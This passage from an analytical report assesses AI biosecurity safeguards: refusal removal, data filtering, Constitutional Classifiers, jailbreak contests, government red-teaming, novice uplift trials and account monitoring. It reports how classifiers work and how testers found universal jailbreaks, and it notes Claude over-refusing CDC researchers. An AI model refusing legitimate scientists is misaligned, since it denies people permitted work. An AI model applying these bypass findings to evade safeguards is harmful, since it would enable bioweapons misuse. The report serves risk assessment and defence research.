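The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later released the weights, as TechInformed reported. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo followed in the autumn. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, published a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, but it was about cyberattacks. We can't learn from it, or from OpenAI's result for gpt-oss, how much Kimi K3 could help with biology. To know the worst case for one of these newer models, someone would have to remove its refusals, train it further on biology and test it again.

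### Leaving the knowledge out

If refusals fail because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

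The filtered models did much worse on proxy questions for dangerous biological knowledge, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, whereas other existing safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Stephen Casper, a lead author of the paper, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

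That is too strong as a general statement. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models were first trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single fine-tuning run of that kind would reverse the filter for about $50. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to use it. Those may be larger obstacles than the money, and a novice would be unlikely to overcome them alone.

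An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. No combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

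Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. It still found no clear difference in biological ability between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose training data had not been reduced in the same way.

In a project involving AISI, Maiwald and colleagues (October 2026) tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers usually release the weights. The team trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with and without data on viruses, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

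Filtering lowered performance on virus proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. On one task, increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on virus proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded data, almost all of the lost performance came back. The most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls the method "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

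These tests measured predictions about proteins, and nobody yet knows how a change in those scores translates into a change in risk. The cost of recovery also rose with model size, so reversing a filter on a very large model might be expensive. The result still weakens the case for relying on filtering alone when the missing data is public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, similarly argues that filtering slows or deters misuse of open biological models but doesn't block it.

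One finding in the protein study is more hopeful. When the team removed data on only some virus families, the models mostly lost ability on those families and could not make up for it from data on the others. Restricting access to newly collected data on dangerous viruses might therefore work where filtering public data would not.

### If frontier models are not closed

The FRI safeguard assumption requires frontier models to be closed, so the experiments on Llama, gpt-oss and the filtered models do not contradict the experts' 0.4% forecast. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result gives some reason to doubt the forecast, because a closed model with a fine-tuning service could meet the assumption as worded. That reason is limited, since the developer can inspect training data, add classifiers or stop offering the service.

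If an open model instead enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the ability in FRI's scenario, an attacker could use a copy without refusals and ignore the closed models, however well protected they were. Of the measures the experts were asked to assume, only DNA screening would still hinder the attacker. The risk would then probably lie between the 0.4% they forecast with all the measures and the 1.25% they forecast without them. No experiment described here shows that an open model has reached that level. If one does, its refusals will offer little protection, and its developer will be unable to recall it.

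## How deployed biological safeguards held up in tests in 2025 and 2026

Developers of the leading closed models no longer rely on refusals alone to block biological misuse. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard*, Anthropic added classifiers to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent several layers of defence that July. Testers have since attacked such systems many times, and their results are directly relevant to the FRI forecast, which assumes this kind of protection.

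### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system, which uses one classifier to screen users' prompts and another to screen the model's replies. The constitution is a written list of what to allow and what to block. A language model without refusal training used the list to write many harmful and harmless examples. The researchers added translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak, then trained the classifiers on the whole set. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can revise the list and generate new examples.

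The output classifier has to work while the reply is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token it estimates

*p*(*y* = 1 | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ)

which is the probability that the complete reply will be harmful (*y* = 1), given its first *k* tokens. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the reply. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimates after three successive sentences are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.65. The reply ends after the third sentence, but the service can't take back what the user has already seen. The researchers therefore penalised wrong estimates at every token during training, so that the classifier would learn to recognise a harmful reply early.

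Sharma and colleagues say that the output classifier defends against many common jailbreaks, including adversarial suffixes and many-shot prompts. An attacker might respond by asking the model to answer in code, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block such requests.

### What attackers achieved against them

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the work, reports three tests.

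| Test | Subject | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited contest, prototype system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test, improved system | Chemical weapons | 10,000 prompts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | Chemical weapons | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |

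The best-known result, the fall from 86% to 4.4%, comes from questions about chemical weapons. Only the contest included biology, and it mixed biology with three other subjects.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in about as much detail as that model. Six detailed answers could still be useful to an attacker, so some dangerous information may have got out even though nobody found a universal jailbreak. One entry seemed to succeed at first, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

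The prototype was too strict and too expensive for ordinary use. The improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one conversation in 260. This increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. The improved version also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

For the first five days of the system's public demonstration, no participant got answers to all eight questions. Four did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. Two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. An automatic grader showed them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could have fixed weaknesses and investigated the accounts involved.

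*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, and the British and American government institutes helped test. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a small probe first checks the model's internal activity for signs of harmful content. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier examines the prompt and the reply together. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because each one leads to a closer check instead of a refusal.

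The new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries and added about 1% to computing costs. Testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Anthropic also found that some jailbreaks that worked on the older classifiers made the model much less capable, cutting its score on a hard science test from 74% to as low as 32%. Zhu and colleagues had found almost no such loss from adversarial suffixes, so how much capability the model loses seems to depend heavily on the jailbreak method.

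A model can also have a low average refusal rate but refuse biologists much more often. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), an article for The Next Web, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A developer could lower the threshold for blocking requests to stop more attackers, but this would also block more scientists like these.

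### From ten minutes to seven hours

Government testers have had more success than the participants in Anthropic's contests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

However, the jailbreaks had become much harder to find. For two leading models released six months apart, the institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. It took 10 minutes for the earlier model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long, because it required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

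This comparison covers two unnamed models in one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, one of the institute's researchers, reports that the same model takes about five hours to jailbreak for biology but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies adds that recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. The institute also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, and it warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

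More capable models have not been much harder to jailbreak. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). The institute attributes the progress mainly to how much effort companies put into defence. A company that puts in less effort may therefore release an equally capable model that is easy to jailbreak.

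A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would not stop a well-organised group. Once someone has found a jailbreak, less skilled people can use it until the developer fixes the vulnerability. Expert hours may also become a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak, since UK AISI announced in February 2026 an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

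The institute supports safeguards because it expects them to delay cheap and widespread misuse, creating an "adaptation buffer" in which governments and others can prepare. The length of that buffer depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones, and the institute estimated that they were four to eight months behind. If a dangerous ability reached open models on that schedule, even perfect protection of closed models would provide a buffer of less than a year. That could be enough time to tighten the screening of DNA orders if governments were ready to act, but it would not hold down risk through 2028 by itself.

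### Why one test found no jailbreaks and another found them everywhere

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested the main closed models for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced tester designed 500 more. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

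Random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. These costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. No attack of either kind was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The prices cover all five fields together, so $58 is not the price of a biological jailbreak. In biology, the expert-designed attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In every other field, Grok 4.5 was as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker. The developer seems to have strengthened the biological safeguards in particular, which fits the British finding that companies defend some subjects much better than others.

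Universal jailbreaks could still exist for the systems where FAR.AI found none. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. FAR.AI's techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so if the sample was representative, up to about 300,000 of them might still work. FAR.AI also tested only fixed attacks. Attacks that adjust to the target's replies require more resources but can be especially effective against the strongest defences.

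The biology scores are also uncertain because the team's automatic grader missed about a third of the successes that human judges found genuine. At that error rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass, so the grader's errors can't have fallen evenly on every attack, but some biological jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted.

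*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a May 2026 report from the networking company Cisco, reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing 15 closed models on many kinds of harm. When attackers could continue the conversation and adapt to each reply, they succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 11.16% of these longer attacks. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%.

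In July, Constantin reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88%. That number matches the highest result in Cisco's May report, which covered everything from profanity to weapons, so it is probably not a result for biology.

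The main tests defined success differently:

| Test | What counted as a success | Could attackers adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A method that works across many requests and gives accurate answers | Yes | Found in every system |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | A method that works on at least 75% of requests in one field | No | None in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Conley and Chang | A single attack that reaches its goal | Yes | 7.89% to 88.30% of attacks |

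A method that gets answers to 20% of biology requests has a 20% success rate by Cisco's definition, but FAR.AI would not count it as a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, FAR.AI's definition is closer to what a novice would need, since a long project involves many questions and a novice can't easily tell which answers are wrong. Someone with training who needed help with only one step might be satisfied with a method that usually failed.

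The tests also covered different systems. Conley and Chang examined older models and did not test finished products with their content filters. FAR.AI's results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026.

### What a jailbroken answer is worth

None of these tests measured whether the answers would help anyone make a weapon. Several studies have tried to measure this directly by giving AI models to novices.

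Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with AI models and the internet, others with the internet alone. According to the abstract, those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this number is an odds ratio. The reported accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, which is closer to three and a half times as high. These figures are consistent with the odds ratio, since multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

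This is still a large effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test in FRI's forecast, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. But participants did all the tasks on a computer, not in a laboratory.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, because it comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, and participants who never met a refusal would have had no difficulty to report. Many test questions may also have been too ordinary to trigger a safeguard. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with its new classifiers halfway through the study, so the result is little evidence of how well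 those classifiers work.

A laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site found much less uplift (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. Both groups could use the internet. The AI models ran without safety classifiers, so in that respect the trial resembled a situation where every attacker had already got past them.

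Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Only nine people succeeded in total, so the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The group with AI got further on most of the intermediate steps, though. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

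UK AISI's internal studies are less reassuring. Non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as those with only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference from Active Site's result. The models of 2025 seem to have helped novices considerably with written work and modestly with laboratory work. Newer models might help more. Neither Active Site's trial nor the written tests measured how much a jailbreak would help a trained biologist.

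Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the laboratory results before seeing them. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. The virologists expected 40%.

The median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 of the 65 people who answered again afterwards lowered their estimate, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Based on respondents' answers about a future trial, the median would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. It would rise to 1.3% if half of participants succeeded, close to the 1.25% in FRI's influenza scenario. Respondents did not expect such results soon, and predicted a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

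These answers suggest that the forecasters would quickly raise their estimates if laboratory uplift appeared. Until then, a successful jailbreak matters mainly as a warning of what would happen with a more capable model.

### Watching accounts

Account monitoring can catch people whose requests get past both refusals and classifiers. It also makes jailbreaks harder to develop, because an attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. If each failed attempt has an independent chance *d* of losing the account, the chance of keeping it through *n* failures is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If *d* were 1%, a value chosen only for illustration, about 5% of attackers would still have their accounts after 300 failures. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration averaged nearly 900 chats each. On a live service, an attacker would need new accounts, a different model to practise on, or a jailbreak someone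 else had already found.

There is some evidence that monitoring catches real users. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that the company had also stopped attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance.

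Nobody knows how many users Anthropic's monitoring missed, so the cases it caught can't be used to estimate what share of misuse it detects. Research that could support a weapon may also have a legitimate purpose. But the users it caught were scientists, and a trained biologist may be able to do far more with a model's help than the novices in Active Site's trial could.
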